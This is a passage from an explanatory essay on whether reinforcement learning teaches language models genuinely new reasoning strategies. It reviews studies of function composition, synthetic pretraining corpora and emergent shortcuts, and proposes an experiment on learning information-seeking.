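Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct solutions. After this training on the same two-function problems, the model solved 15% of problems with new pairs of functions, compared with 64% after reinforcement learning, and never more than 2.6% of three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting. Afterwards, that mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

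Training did more than make likely answers more likely. On five nested functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. This is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found on ordinary mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training put little pressure on those models to learn a new skill because they could already solve most of the problems.

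The skill carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

The experiment shows that Llama learned to work from the inside out on functions it had never combined. These abilities are new in practice, but they rely on an old strategy. Llama had surely seen nested functions many times in ordinary code, so the experiment can't show that this strategy was absent from its training text.

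Other studies disagree about how much reinforcement learning can do here. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if it had included only single problems. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) found that models learned to combine program steps during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations.

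Part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the training problems. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve two-function problems given enough attempts, so some of its attempts earned a reward. A model that starts on chains of three to five parts, without having seen any chain, may never earn a reward, and so have nothing to learn from. The kind of problem also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that practice on single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills. An agent faces such a combined task when it has to use one tool's output to decide what to look up next.

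Reinforcement learning has helped less on tasks that need a very different approach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used it to train a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The trained model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, up from almost none, but its score stayed near zero on problems with new kinds of motion, such as repeating paths. *OMEGA* (2025) also found strong gains on separate mathematical skills but almost none on problems that required a new solution strategy.

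### How much exposure is enough?

Researchers can avoid guessing what web text contains by creating the whole training corpus themselves. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They knew how many arithmetic operations each problem needed and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

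In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved first-attempt accuracy but didn't increase the share that the model could solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, increased that share by up to 42% on harder problems. The gains vanished when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard. This partly explains the conflicting results in mathematics, since reinforcement learning has little room to increase the share of problems solved on a benchmark that resembles the pretraining data.

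A second experiment varied how often the model had seen a story setting. The same arithmetic problem can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers gave the model many problems in one setting and only a few very simple ones in the other, then applied reinforcement learning to both.

| Share of pretraining data from the less familiar setting | Did reinforcement learning transfer the harder skills to it? |
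|---|---|
| 0% | No |
| 0.1% | No |
| 1% | Yes, even to problems with 20 operations |

A few simple examples were enough for the model to connect its existing skills to the new setting. But the failure at 0.1% shows that having some examples in the data doesn't guarantee success. The 1% threshold shouldn't be applied to web text, because these models were tiny and a strategy that made up 1% of a web-sized corpus would be extremely common. The experiment also varied only the setting of a problem and did not vary whether the model had seen anyone look for information.

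### Building shortcuts that pretraining never contained

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols, in which every legal step replaces one symbol with a string or a string with one symbol. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining text contained only single steps like these.

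Reinforcement learning then trained the model to reduce a long string to a final symbol. The reward depended only on the answer's format and whether the final symbol was correct. The model had 256 tokens per answer, which was too few for the ordinary steps on the harder problems. To solve those, it had to take shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step.

The 80 test problems span five levels of difficulty. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest levels, so its average success rate on them was probably below one in ten thousand. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

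Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could check each step. At first, training mostly made the ordinary steps more reliable. Valid shortcuts became common later and overtook the ordinary steps after about 12,500 updates. By the end of training, most of the shortcuts that combined successive steps were ones the model had found earlier.

Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The reason is that it copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened not to matter. GRPO compares successes with failures. Ignoring some details of the algorithm, its push on any feature of an attempt is proportional to

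k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

where G is the number of attempts in the group, n is the number that succeed, and k⁺ and k⁻ are the numbers of successes and failures that contain the feature. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. The result is 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would copy it from the one success.

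The shortcuts still depended on pretraining, emerging reliably only if the pretraining text often had several reductions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues scattered the reductions but kept their total number about the same, the model did not develop shortcuts in the same way. They conclude that reinforcement learning built the shortcuts by combining components the model had learned in pretraining.

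They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits, after teaching it to remove one gate at a time. At four levels of difficulty, removing gates singly took more space than the model had. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at these levels within 16 attempts, whereas before it had rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. It also learned one shortcut that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. Qwen's pretraining data presumably included text about logic, so the test is weaker evidence that the shortcuts were new to the model than that the training method works in a larger model.

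*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, makes the same case for ordinary language models. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed on even with extensive sampling. Such a result can show that a solution was out of the base model's practical reach, but not that the strategy behind it was absent from the training text, since nobody outside the developers knows what text such base models were trained on.

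The artificial-language training text never contained the shortcuts as complete steps, so reinforcement learning can plausibly produce a procedure that is absent from training text if the text contains its parts. But the model was given the whole problem at the start, so it never had to seek information.

### A test that could decide it

For a direct test, researchers would remove all information-seeking from a training corpus, train a language model on what remained, and then reward the model in tasks where it has to find something out. To separate the three meanings of "never showed", they would need several versions of the corpus that were otherwise as similar as possible.

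| Information-seeking in the training text | What success after reinforcement learning would show |
|---|---|
| None | Reward can produce it without any example or description |
| Descriptions only | Reward can turn an explanation into a habit |
| A small, known share of acted-out examples | Reward can make a rare strategy usual |
| The normal amount | Comparison for the other three |

Suppose the task is to say what is in a locked box, and a note in one of ten drawers gives the answer. A model that opens drawers at random will sometimes find the note, and training will reward it for opening drawers. This isn't enough to show information-seeking, because the model might open drawers even when it already has the answer. To check, researchers could sometimes put the answer in the prompt and see whether the model stops opening drawers. They could also test the model on a different kind of task,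 such as finding a fault in a program, where the useful actions have different names. If it searches only when it needs information, even on a kind of task it never trained on, it has learned more than a fixed routine.

The hardest part would be cleaning the corpus. People ask each other questions in nearly every conversation, and characters in stories open letters to find out what they say. A model trained on web text with all of this removed might barely understand language, and a filter would still miss some cases. An artificial corpus, like those of Zhang, Neubig and Yue or Abdulsalam and colleagues, would be much easier to control, but the results might not carry over to ordinary models. Rewriting documents, as Gandhi and colleagues did, is a possible compromise.

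The test may not need a large model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a 1-billion-parameter model's results on school mathematics after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining.

None of the 2026 studies has everything needed to answer this question. Abdulsalam and colleagues control the pretraining text but leave nothing hidden for the model to discover, while Kou and colleagues trace a word through real training data without removing it. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on training models to search for information and lists adapting to unfamiliar search environments as an open problem.

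The case where the text only describes information-seeking may be the most interesting, because there is almost no direct evidence about it. Gemma could write out the UCB rule and calculate which arm to explore, but it usually pulled a different one, so a model that can describe a strategy may not use it. But if a model acted on a description even once in a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning would have something to reward. If the text contained no information-seeking at all, a model would probably still learn to open drawers, as earlier agents learned to run tests in small worlds. Whether it would then look for a fault in a program is much less certain.
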